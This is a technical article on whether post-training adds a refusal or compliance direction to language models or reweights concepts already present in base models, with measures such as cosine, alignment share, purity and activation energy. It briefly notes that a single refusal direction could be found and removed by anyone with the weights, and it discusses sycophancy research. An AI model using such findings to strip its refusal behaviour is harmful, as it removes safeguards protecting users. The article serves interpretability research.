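# Does RLHF add a compliance direction to a language model, or reshape the concepts it already has? Evidence from base and instruction-tuned models

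## Base models, tuned models and the competing answers

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers train it further to make an instruction-tuned model, an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Several developers publish both models. Because the two share an architecture and differ only in their weights, a researcher can give them the same text and compare the numbers each one computes internally.

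Comparing base and tuned models can help show what the further training does inside the network. It might add an internal signal for complying or refusing that the base model lacks. Or it might change how strongly concepts learned in pretraining, such as harm, truth or political leaning, are activated and how they affect the model's behavior. The difference matters in practice. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, point out that a method for steering truthfulness developed on a base model also works on the tuned one if both represent truth in the same way. And if refusal depends on a single added signal, anyone with the weights could try to find and remove it.

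### From text prediction to an assistant

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a base model and to a model tuned from it. Both name George W. Bush first, but only the tuned model stops after answering. The base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, continues with scraps of web text that name the governor of Florida, mention John McCain, list an executive order, include a fragment about plant breeders' rights and finally describe the calendar of 2009. The tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 405B further, replies in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

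Developers turn a base model into a tuned model in stages, together called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but applies it to example answers, so the model learns to imitate them token by token. Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better. It works on whole responses and also pushes the model away from the worse answer, which imitation cannot do. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT. It then trained a separate reward model to score answers, using human comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to raise its scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Many recent pipelines add reinforcement learning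 with verifiable rewards, in which a checker (such as a unit test or a known answer to a maths problem) replaces the human judgement. Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards.

All of this training acts on the same transformer, which carries a vector called the residual stream for each token. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector learned for that token in the vocabulary. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

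Concepts often vary along a direction in this space. Du and colleagues find a direction for truth by taking the difference between the average activations on true statements and on false statements. This method, called difference in means, also works for harmful and harmless requests.

Comparing directions across the two networks makes sense only because one was trained from the other. Two models trained from scratch would lay out their 4,096 numbers in unrelated ways. A tuned model starts with the base model's layout, and post-training may change it only slightly. Meta planned to pretrain the 405B model for 1.2 million steps, with a learning rate peaking at 8 × 10⁻⁵, and fine-tuned its largest models for about 9,000 steps at 10⁻⁵. The base and tuned models therefore plausibly share a coordinate system, but this still needs checking. Researchers usually do so with a transfer test, taking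 a direction found in one model and looking for the same effect in the other.

### What "RLHF" usually covers

Strictly, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is preference training by reinforcement learning against a reward that represents human judgement. Many papers use the term for all of post-training, which can be misleading, as it is for the most studied pair of models. Meta attributes the tuned versions to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RLHF in its model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, but describes a different procedure in its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

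In each of six rounds, Meta staff collected new human comparisons and trained a reward model on top of the pretrained checkpoint. For rejection sampling, the best current model generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected one. The selected answers, synthetic data and a little human-written material made up the SFT set. After training on this set, the team applied DPO. They also tried PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm of the original recipe, but found that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially at following instructions. Finally, they averaged the weights of models from different runs. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), which compares political representations in Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning, states that the pipeline contains no reinforcement learning at any stage.

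Human feedback still shapes the DPO pairs and, through the reward model's choices, the SFT data, so imitation and preference training aren't fully separate in Llama's case. The post-training data also includes over 25 million synthetic examples and covers code, tool use, long documents and several languages. A difference between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reflects the combined effect of all this training. Without intermediate checkpoints, researchers can't attribute it to preference training, let alone to RLHF in the strict sense. Du and colleagues do include models trained only with SFT, and this reference covers tests by training stage later.

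### Three kinds of compliance

"Compliance" is as loose a word as "RLHF". It can mean carrying out a request rather than refusing it. It can also mean agreeing with the user's opinion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as siding with a stance the user expresses or hints at, even where the facts or sound judgement point the other way. It scores answers by how far they endorse the stance and counts only prompts where the stance is false, which excludes mistakes a model would make anyway. Finally, compliance can mean obeying an instruction about form, such as a word limit or a required heading. This is measured by IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, on which Meta reports a score of 80.4 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

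Following instructions, agreeing with the user and complying with harmful requests can occur separately. A model asked to check a sum can do so and tell the user the sum is wrong. A model asked to explain how to make a poison in three bullet points can refuse in exactly three bullet points. There is no reason to assume that one direction governs all of these behaviours, so a result about refusal does not establish anything about flattery.

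### Three answers and what they predict

1. *A new direction.* Post-training creates a direction along which the base model's activations do not vary in any systematic way. If so, a direction found in the tuned model should resemble nothing that the same procedure finds in the base model, and a direction taken from the base model should do little in the tuned one. A sparse dictionary fitted to both models at once should contain features that only the tuned model uses.
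2. *Redistribution.* The concept directions stay where they were, but the same text now produces larger projections on some of them and smaller ones on others. Directions from the two models should nearly coincide, and transfer should work both ways. What should change is the activation energy, the average squared length of the projections.
3. *A changed effect.* Directions and projections both stay roughly as they were, but later layers respond to them differently. Measurements at the layer itself should then show almost no difference. Pushing the activations along the direction and watching the output should show a large one.

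Early results do not consistently support any one of these answers. Du and colleagues find that truth directions in base and tuned models are very similar, which rules out a new direction for that concept. For refusal, they find different directions, and the base model's direction has limited effect in the tuned model, which suggests that tuning added a new one. Yet the tuned model's refusal direction does work when they apply it to the base model, which counts against any strong version of that claim. If the base model's later layers already turn that direction into refusals, pretraining must have built the mechanism that does this.

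Redistribution and changed effect can also occur together. On 84 prompts, Tam finds that the spread of scores along a partisan axis is less than a third as large in the tuned model as in the base model, which is redistribution. She also argues that tuning cut the causal path from that axis to the text. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 study of DPO by Lee and others, which found that the vectors that promote toxic text survived the training and that the model learned small offsets, spread across the network, that bypass them.

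In 2023, the LIMA paper made a related argument about behaviour. Its Superficial Alignment Hypothesis says that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. Lambert thinks this is wrong. Reinforcement learning on maths problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores then rise on a range of other reasoning tests, so the change is hard to call superficial. Lambert does accept a milder view, that post-training mostly draws out potential already in the base model, but expects it to remain correct only for light post-training. Compute for post-training has grown quickly, and by 2026 some developers were training many specialist models and distilling them into one. Findings from Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, may therefore reflect a lighter kind of tuning than current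 models undergo.

This debate is about abilities, so it doesn't decide between the three answers, which are about representations. RLHF could add a direction that switches on an old ability, or build a new ability from old directions. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the popular picture of RLHF as a removable filter on a neutral core, because fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the model's knowledge and so leaves no separate module to remove. This is true but doesn't decide between the answers either, since shared weights can still write a new direction into the residual stream.

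### Why the mathematics of RLHF does not decide it

There is a tempting shortcut. The standard objective of RLHF has an exact solution, and the solution looks like redistribution. For a prompt $x$, write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$, $r(x,y)$ for the reward, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model at the start of preference training. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

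The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show why it matters. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. With it, the optimum is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

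where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see this, solve the formula for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substitute it into the objective. The reward terms cancel and leave $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when $\pi=\pi^{*}$. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

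Suppose the starting model gives a blunt answer 80% of the time and a warm one 20%, and the reward model scores the warm one higher by 0.3. With $\beta=0.1$ the odds of the warm answer rise by a factor of $e^{3}$, about 20, and its probability goes to 83%. With $\beta=1$ it only reaches 25%. (Shapira and colleagues write the exponent as $\beta r$, so in their paper a large $\beta$ means strong optimisation, the reverse of the convention here.)

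The formula also applies beyond RLHF. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same form for verifiable rewards, with only the source of $r$ changed, and DPO aims at the same objective more directly. The formula therefore also applies, as an idealisation, to Llama 3.1's preference stage. But the reference model there is the SFT model, so the formula relates the final model to the SFT model and leaves out whatever SFT did to the base model.

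Even if preference training only reweights what a model could already say, it may still change the concepts inside the model in other ways. One reason is that reweighting is a weak constraint. A language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, and an exponential factor can make a very rare answer the usual one.

The larger problem is that the formula describes a distribution over answers, not the network that produces them. Shapira and colleagues derive it for what they call the "unparameterized" problem, in which the optimiser chooses the probabilities directly, without a network. Korbak and colleagues add that the network may be unable to represent the target, and that methods applied at decoding time can aim for the same kind of target without changing the weights. For example, one can draw an answer from the starting model, keep it with probability $\exp((r-r_{\max})/\beta)$,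 where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draw again. The answers kept this way follow $\pi^{*}$ exactly, even though the network is unchanged.

When training does change the weights, it can produce the same output on a given prompt by any of the three routes. Let $h$ be the residual stream at some middle layer, and suppose the log-odds of a complying over a refusing reply are roughly $g\cdot h$, where $g$ summarizes the effect of the later layers. Training can shift these log-odds by a given amount $\delta$ by adding to $h$ a component along a direction the base model never used, by enlarging or shrinking the component along an existing concept, or by leaving $h$ alone and changing $g$. Telling the three apart on that prompt therefore requires examining the model's internals.

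### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of activations in the base and tuned models uses the same text, layer and token position. If each model writes its own continuation, the texts diverge and so do the activations, whatever training did. Position matters even within a single model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the residual stream at one layer of a tuned Qwen3-1.7B and found an average length of about 1,577 over prompt tokens and about 840 over generated ones, a ratio of roughly 3.5 when squared. If a comparison used prompt tokens from one model and generated tokens from the other, a difference this large could be mistaken for an effect of tuning.

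Du and colleagues handle this by giving both models fixed statements, each preceded by four worked examples, so that the base model can pick up the task from the context. Tam uses unfinished sentences and reads layer 18 in both models. Her study also shows that measuring both models on the same axis does not guarantee a neutral comparison, because she fitted the partisan axis on the tuned model. She warns that the base model's scores should be read only as a spread along a shared line, not as partisan leanings.

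The most stubborn difficulty is the chat template, the special tokens that mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin. A base model's training usually includes only a few special tokens, for the start and end of a text and for padding. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that chat-formatted prompts make Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) finds that the embeddings of the chat markers are exactly zero in one 8-billion-parameter base model, because only the instruction stage trains them. It finds nonzero embeddings in a related 3-billion-parameter model. A template in the download doesn't show that a base model can use it. According to *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), Qwen3-8B-Base ships with the tuned model's template unchanged, while Seed-OSS-36B-Base has none, so one has to be borrowed.

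Comparing the two models on plain text, without the chat template, may miss a good part of what tuning did. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) finds that 40% of the features specific to a chat model fire mainly on template tokens, and that much of the chat behaviour is concentrated there. But keeping the template means giving the base model tokens it may never have learned.

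Researchers have partly controlled for differences in how base and tuned models are prompted and how they generate text. *As a Language Model* (2026) tests both base and tuned models with and without the chat template, which separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the format, at least where the base model can interpret the template's markers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gives the base model plain text to complete and adds a run in which the tuned model receives the same wording inside its template. This rules out wording as the explanation for a difference between the models, though the template might still explain it. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* compares logits after a single pass over an identical prompt instead of generating text, because base models do not emit an end-of-turn token and run on to the length limit.

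The other difficulty is that some base models already answer questions much as a tuned model would. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested whether base models answer a question or just continue the text, as when a model asked for the capital of France may go on to ask for the capital of Germany. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template, while the Qwen2.5 models did best with no template, answering 100% of the time. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also describes strong instruction-following in the Qwen2.5 base models. Their pretraining data probably included a good deal of question-and-answer text, although their behaviour alone cannot prove it.

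These two problems bias the results in opposite directions. A base model that can't read the chat template looks more different from its tuned version than it is, so tuning appears to add more than it does. Conversational pretraining data makes tuning appear to add less, because a direction that "already exists" in a Qwen2.5 base model may have come from the kind of data that other developers save for SFT. The Llama 3.1 pair is safer on this count, but its pretraining data runs to December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, and presumably includes many web pages that quote chatbots, including their refusals.

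## How alignment, energy and purity are measured

Comparing the two models on the same text, at the same layer and token position, gives two residual-stream vectors per text, one from each model. A new direction, a redistribution and a changed effect would show up differently in these vectors, and researchers use a handful of scores to look for these differences. The scores are easy to calculate, but it is harder to know how high a score would be if nothing interesting had happened.

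### From texts to a direction

Most comparisons start with difference in means. Write $h(x)$ for the activation on text $x$. Take a set $P$ of texts that show some concept or behaviour and a contrasting set $N$ that do not, average the activations on each set, and subtract:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}h(x)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}h(x),\qquad v=\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}.$$

The length of $\Delta$ is the distance between the two averages, and the unit vector $v$ is its direction. If the texts come in matched pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same $\Delta$. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) classify a new text by projecting its activation onto $v$ and checking which side of the midpoint between the two groups it falls on.

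The direction picks up every average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. Liu and colleagues contrasted medical prompts in which missing a patient is worse than a false alarm with prompts in which the reverse is true. Their direction separated the two kinds perfectly from the earliest layers, which they attributed to the different wording. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) describes a subtler case, using pairs of sentences such as one that calls the Sun a star and one that calls it a planet. If the activation comes from the last word, the difference between the two sentences mixes the model's representation of truth with the identity of the last word. Vicidomini therefore ended each sentence with a full stop and read the activation there. Without the full stop, a single direction did almost as well as a probe (a simple classifier) that used the whole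 vector, which made truth look much more one-dimensional than it was. The gap in AUC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one, was 0.016 without the full stop and 0.094 with it.

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests is similarly ambiguous because it could represent harm, refusal, or topics that happen to be more common in one set of requests.

### Cosine between models

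Computing $v$ in both models gives two unit vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them is their dot product:

$$\cos(v_{\text{base}},v_{\text{tuned}})=v_{\text{base}}\cdot v_{\text{tuned}}.$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It ignores length, so if tuning doubled the distance between harmful and harmless requests along an unchanged direction, the cosine would still be 1.

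A low cosine is harder to interpret, because two directions can differ without standing for different behaviours. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared steering vectors made from seven types of prompt, using 36 behaviour datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For the same behaviour, different prompt types produced clearly different directions that worked about equally well.

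*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) computes the direction that most promotes a concept's words at a single activation, instead of averaging over many texts. In early layers, these local directions for the same concept are nearly perpendicular from one context to the next, and in most models their cosine stays below 0.2 even in later layers. Averages over many texts are steadier, so this figure doesn't apply to difference in means. But a comparison that changes the texts along with the model could produce a low cosine that has nothing to do with training.

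### Projection onto concepts the base model has

The cosine compares the tuned direction with a single base direction. To ask whether the tuned direction is a new mixture of old concepts, one needs several. Take $k$ unit concept directions $c_1,\dots,c_k$ from the base model, perhaps for harm, truth and anger, and find an orthonormal basis for the space they span, that is, $k$ perpendicular unit vectors. Put these in the columns of a $d\times k$ matrix $U$, where $d$ is the length of the residual stream. For any direction $v$, the product $U^{\top}v$ gives its coordinates in the concept subspace, and $UU^{\top}v$ is its projection, the nearest vector to $v$ that lies in the subspace. The alignment share is the fraction of squared length that survives the projection:

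$$a(v)=\frac{\lVert U^{\top}v\rVert^{2}}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}}.$$

A share of 1 means that $v$ is a linear combination of the listed concepts, and a share of 0 means that it is perpendicular to all of them. Squared lengths are convenient because the shares inside and outside the subspace then add up to 1. With only one concept, the share is the squared cosine between $v$ and that concept.

Other studies apply the same ratio to other vectors. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) applies it to changes in a model's weights. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to gradients, which point along the activation changes that most affect next-token prediction.

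One direction per concept may be too few. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) filters the activations of individual sentences and measures how much energy remains. Keeping the twenty leading directions instead of one raises the remaining energy by 7.2 percentage points for sentiment, 13.2 for depression and 15.1 for political stance. Extra directions can only add energy, so the gains alone are weak evidence that one direction is too few, but their sizes suggest that a single direction captures sentiment better than it captures political stance.

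If each model has its own concept subspace, principal angles compare the two. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, who use them on weight matrices, give the recipe. Multiply the two bases to form $M=U_{\text{base}}^{\top}U_{\text{tuned}}$, compute its singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge s_k$, and take

$$\theta_i=\arccos(s_i).$$

The smallest angle, $\theta_1$, is between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. Each later angle is between the closest pair perpendicular to the pairs already picked. If the base subspace is spanned by harm and truth, and the tuned one by harm and a direction perpendicular to both, the principal angles are 0° and 90°. The average of $s_i^2$, here 0.5, summarises the overlap in one number.

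Even when they are 90°, principal angles alone cannot show whether tuning created a new concept or moved an old one. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded neurons in monkeys that prepared an arm movement and then made it. Activity in the two phases lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, yet a simple linear map took one to the other. Tuning could similarly move a language model's existing concept to a new subspace.

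### Purity, and three directions compared

The alignment share does not reveal whether a direction relies on one concept or on many. For that, define purity as the largest single concept's part of the energy inside the subspace:

$$p(v)=\frac{\max_j\,(c_j\cdot v)^2}{\lVert U^{\top}v\rVert^{2}}.$$

This is only a working definition, because "purity" has no settled meaning, and $p(v)$ is not comparable with any of the following measures. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses the older meaning from cluster analysis, which is the fraction of items that belong to the most common class in their cluster. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) builds a purity matrix, in which each entry measures how well a small network can predict one concept from the representation of another. *SPARC* (2025) calls a sparse-autoencoder feature pure if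 the images that activate it most strongly share a label, but warns that labels may be incomplete.

An example shows how the scores can disagree. Let the space have four perpendicular axes. The first three are concepts in the base model, such as harm, illegality and politeness, and the base model doesn't use the fourth. A behaviour direction, such as one for refusing, changes in one of two ways.

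| Direction | Harm, illegality, politeness, unused | Alignment share | Purity | Cosine with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Tuned model A | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Tuned model B | (0.48, 0.36, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

All three vectors have length 1. For B, the alignment share is $0.48^2+0.36^2=0.36$, and the purity is $0.48^2/0.36=0.64$. The cosine is $0.8\times0.48+0.6\times0.36=0.60$ for B and $0.8\times0.6=0.48$ for A.

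In model A, the behaviour still consists entirely of old concepts, although illegality has dropped out and politeness now dominates. In model B, 64% of the squared length lies on an axis that the base model never used. Yet by cosine B is closer to the base. The reason is that B's old part, (0.48, 0.36), has exactly the base model's proportions, while A has rearranged its concepts. Whenever the base direction lies inside the concept subspace,

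$$\cos(v_{\text{base}},v_{\text{tuned}})=\sqrt{a(v_{\text{tuned}})}\times\cos\!\big(v_{\text{base}},\,UU^{\top}v_{\text{tuned}}\big).$$

For A this is $1\times0.48$, and for B it is $0.6\times1$. A single cosine therefore mixes how much of the direction is old with how far the old part has turned. Reporting the two factors separately avoids this.

Purity is the same in all three rows, so it cannot distinguish A from B. It also doesn't show that the largest concept in A changed from harm to politeness. A purity score gives little information about continuity between two models unless the largest concept is also named.

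### Activation energy, with and without the mean

Everything so far concerns where directions point. Redistribution is a claim about how strongly a model uses them, which researchers measure by activation energy. For $n$ texts with activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$ and average $\bar h$, the energy along a unit direction $u$ has an uncentred and a centred version:

$$E(u)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u\cdot h_i)^2,\qquad E_c(u)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2.$$

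They differ by the squared average along that direction, $E(u)=E_c(u)+(u\cdot\bar h)^2$. For a subspace, replace the squared dot product by $\lVert U^{\top}h_i\rVert^2$.

The centred version measures only the differences among texts, while the uncentred version also includes what they all have in common. This matters because transformer activations have a large common average and a few dominant directions, which Wang and colleagues give as their reason for subtracting the mean.

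Suppose tuning leaves the directions of four axes unchanged but changes the uncentred energies along them from (4, 3, 2, 1) to (7, 1, 1, 1). The total stays at 10. Every cosine and principal angle would still indicate perfect alignment, even though the first axis's share of the energy rises from 40% to 70%. If that axis represents harm, the increase alone would not show that tuning made the model more sensitive to harm.

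A constant offset could produce the same numbers. If the base activations average zero on the harm axis, their energy of 4 comes entirely from variation among texts. If tuning then adds $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ to the harm coordinate of every text, the energy rises to $4+3=7$. The distance between any two texts along the axis stays the same, and a probe with its threshold moved by 1.73 would separate harmful from harmless texts as well as before.

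The losses on the other axes could arise the same way. If the base activations averaged $\sqrt2$ on the second axis and 1 on the third, and tuning removed both averages, their energies would fall from 3 to 1 and from 2 to 1. The centred energies would then be (4, 1, 1, 1) in both models. Uncentred energies alone therefore can't show whether tuning did more than add one fixed vector to every activation.

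Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, found such offsets in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B by subtracting the base model's activation from the tuned model's on each of 200 harmful requests. About 12, 17 and 16 directions respectively held 95% of the energy of these differences, but after the average difference was subtracted, it took 78, 76 and 80. The first counts were lower because one shift common to all the requests dominated the differences, and harmless prompts showed this shift too. Nakamura gave both models the tuned model's chat template and attributes the shared shift largely to formatting, which is plausible because a base model may never have learned the template's markers.

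An offset can still change behaviour. Because later layers are not linear, a fixed shift along the harm axis could move many texts past the point where those layers start to produce a refusal. This would change the model's default state but not what the axis encodes.

If the centred energy rises, it is useful to check which of its two parts grew. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, the centred energy equals the average variation within each group plus a quarter of the squared gap between the group averages. A larger gap means that the concept has become stronger relative to the rest. More variation within the groups could just mean that the texts differ more in some other respect that overlaps with the axis.

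Raw energies can also mislead because they depend on the overall scale of the activations. If tuning doubled the length of every activation, all energies would quadruple, but their proportions would stay the same. In Llama models, each later layer first rescales the vector to a standard length, so it's safer to compare fractions of total energy as well as raw amounts.

### What chance alone would produce

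Take a random direction, equally likely to point anywhere in $d$ dimensions. Its $d$ squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages $1/d$. Its expected share inside any fixed subspace of $k$ dimensions is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[a(v)]=\frac{k}{d}.$$

In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average $20/4096$, or about 0.5%, of its energy in the span of twenty concept directions, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. The cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016.

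In the small example, with three concepts in four dimensions, chance gives a share of 0.75, so B's 0.36 is below chance. With three concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the same 0.36 would be about 490 times chance, but 64% of the direction would still lie outside the concepts. A share above chance therefore doesn't show that a direction is made up mostly of existing concepts.

Principal angles between random subspaces are close to 90°. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) finds an average of about 88.7° for small random subspaces in a residual stream of roughly 4,000 dimensions. The smallest principal angle is lower because it is measured between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. It is about 82° for two random 20-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions.

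Purity needs its own baseline. A random direction among three perpendicular concepts has an average purity of about 0.70, so the 0.64 in the example is slightly less concentrated than chance. Among twenty concepts, the average falls to about 0.25, so purities from concept lists of different lengths are not comparable.

#### Why $k/d$ is too lenient

Directions computed from real activations lie in the part of the space where activations vary, which can be small. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that what one Llama layer adds to the residual stream clusters in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. Contributions from neighbouring layers on unrelated tokens have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice what it would be if the contributions were spread evenly across all dimensions. If twenty concept directions and a behaviour direction all lay in the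 same 500 dimensions, chance would produce a share of $20/500=4\%$, eight times the usual baseline.

The problem can be far worse. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a direction for resisting sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with random directions of three kinds, 320 of each. For directions drawn evenly from the whole space, the cosines with the real direction had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.014. For random mixtures of the eight directions along which activations varied most, the standard deviation was 0.338. It would have been $1/\sqrt8\approx0.354$ if the real direction had lain entirely within the space spanned by those eight, so about nine-tenths of its squared length lay there. For eight directions out of 5,120, $k/d$ predicts only 0.16%. The eight were not chosen for their meaning, but a researcher who gave them concept names could have reported an alignment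 share of 0.9.

A fairer baseline uses random directions that vary as the activations do. Estimate the covariance matrix $C$ of the activations, draw a standard normal vector $z$, and normalise $C^{1/2}z$. On average, such a direction's share is close to

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(U^{\top}CU)}{\operatorname{tr}(C)},$$

which is the concept subspace's fraction of the centred energy. If the concepts account for 30% of the variation in the activations, a behaviour direction needs a share well above 0.30 to be of interest. Elsayed and colleagues drew their random subspaces in this way. The preparation and movement subspaces overlapped even less than the random ones, so the baseline can also reveal subspaces that avoid each other.

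Uneven energy also makes single results less reliable. Wang and colleagues prove that a uniformly random $k$-dimensional subspace captures $k/d$ of the energy on average, however the energy is spread, but the scatter around that average grows as the energy becomes more concentrated. In Pythia-410M, the gradient energy behaved as if it filled only about 85 of the model's 1,024 dimensions. The share captured by one random direction then typically differs from the average by about 15% of that average, compared with 4% for a random 15-dimensional subspace.

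#### Shuffled labels

Another common control keeps the texts and scrambles their labels. If a direction computed from scrambled labels scores as well as the real one, the concept does not explain the score. This control works well for checking whether a direction can classify new texts. Vicidomini swapped true and false at random within each pair of sentences and reran the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layer. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the real direction reached an AUC of 0.938, and the scrambled ones averaged 0.588. That average is above the chance level of 0.5 because picking the best of 29 layers selects scores that are high by chance.

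Scrambling the labels works badly as a baseline for cosines. Luo and colleagues also flipped the labels within their pairs at random and recomputed the direction. The cosines between scrambled and real directions had a spread of 0.577, and a quarter of them were above 0.5. If each pair's difference lies largely along one line, flipping signs only reverses some of the differences along that line. Their sum is much shorter, but after normalisation it often points the same way as the real direction or directly opposite.

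More data doesn't reduce the cosine's spread, because the sum's component along the real direction and its total length shrink at the same rate as the number of pairs grows. Vicidomini's method is the extreme case. It takes the main axis of the pair differences, which is provably the same whichever sentence in each pair is labeled true, so shuffling can change only which end of the axis counts as true. Overlap between a scrambled direction and the real one is therefore no evidence that the real one is spurious. It is better to compare the length of $\Delta$ or the accuracy on new texts.

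### Noise sets a ceiling

These scores have a floor set by chance and a ceiling set by sampling error. Each direction is estimated from only a few hundred texts, so two estimates of the same direction in the same model will not have a cosine of exactly 1.

To find the ceiling, split the texts at random into two halves, compute the direction from each half in the same model, and take their cosine $r$. This split-half cosine measures how closely two estimates agree when only the sample of texts differs. Since each half has fewer texts than the full set and so is noisier, the Spearman–Brown correction, which *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) applies to brain recordings, adjusts the figure:

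$$R=\frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

If the true directions in the two models are identical, estimates from separate sets of texts should have a cosine of about $\sqrt{R_{\text{base}}R_{\text{tuned}}}$, which is the ceiling for the measured cosine. Suppose the halves agree at 0.80 in the base model and at 0.70 in the tuned one. The corrected values are $R_{\text{base}} = 0.89$ and $R_{\text{tuned}} = 0.82$, so the ceiling is 0.86. A measured cosine of 0.80 between the models then corresponds to about 0.93 without noise, or an angle of about 21° instead of 37°.

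This formula assumes that the errors in the two models' directions are independent. Usually they are not, because both directions come from the same texts, and an unusual text can shift both the same way. The measured cosine can then exceed the ceiling. Computing the base direction from one half of the texts and the tuned direction from the other half makes the errors independent but adds noise.

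Noise also lowers the alignment share, which makes the tuned direction look newer than it is. With $R=0.82$, about 18% of the estimated direction's squared length is sampling error. If that error spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions, nearly all of it falls outside a 20-dimensional subspace. A tuned direction made entirely of old concepts would then score about 0.82 instead of 1, and the shortfall would come from sampling error, not from anything tuning added. Putting the base model's own direction through the same steps shows how much of a shortfall to expect from noise.

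### Which concepts, and how many

In the small example, model A had an alignment share of 1. Removing politeness from the list of concepts lowers that share to 0.36, the same as B's, even though the model hasn't changed. A's purity rises to 1, since harm is now the only listed concept it uses. Adding the fourth axis to the list instead raises B's share to 1. In these scores, "new" means "outside the concepts on the list", so a change along a concept the researcher forgot to list will count as new.

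Purity is even more sensitive to the choice, because it depends on how the subspace is divided. If we replace harm and illegality with a concept of criminal harm along (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and a perpendicular concept in the same plane, the subspace and all the alignment shares stay the same, but the base direction's purity rises from 0.64 to 1. Real concept directions often overlap, and then their separate parts of the energy can sum to more than the whole.

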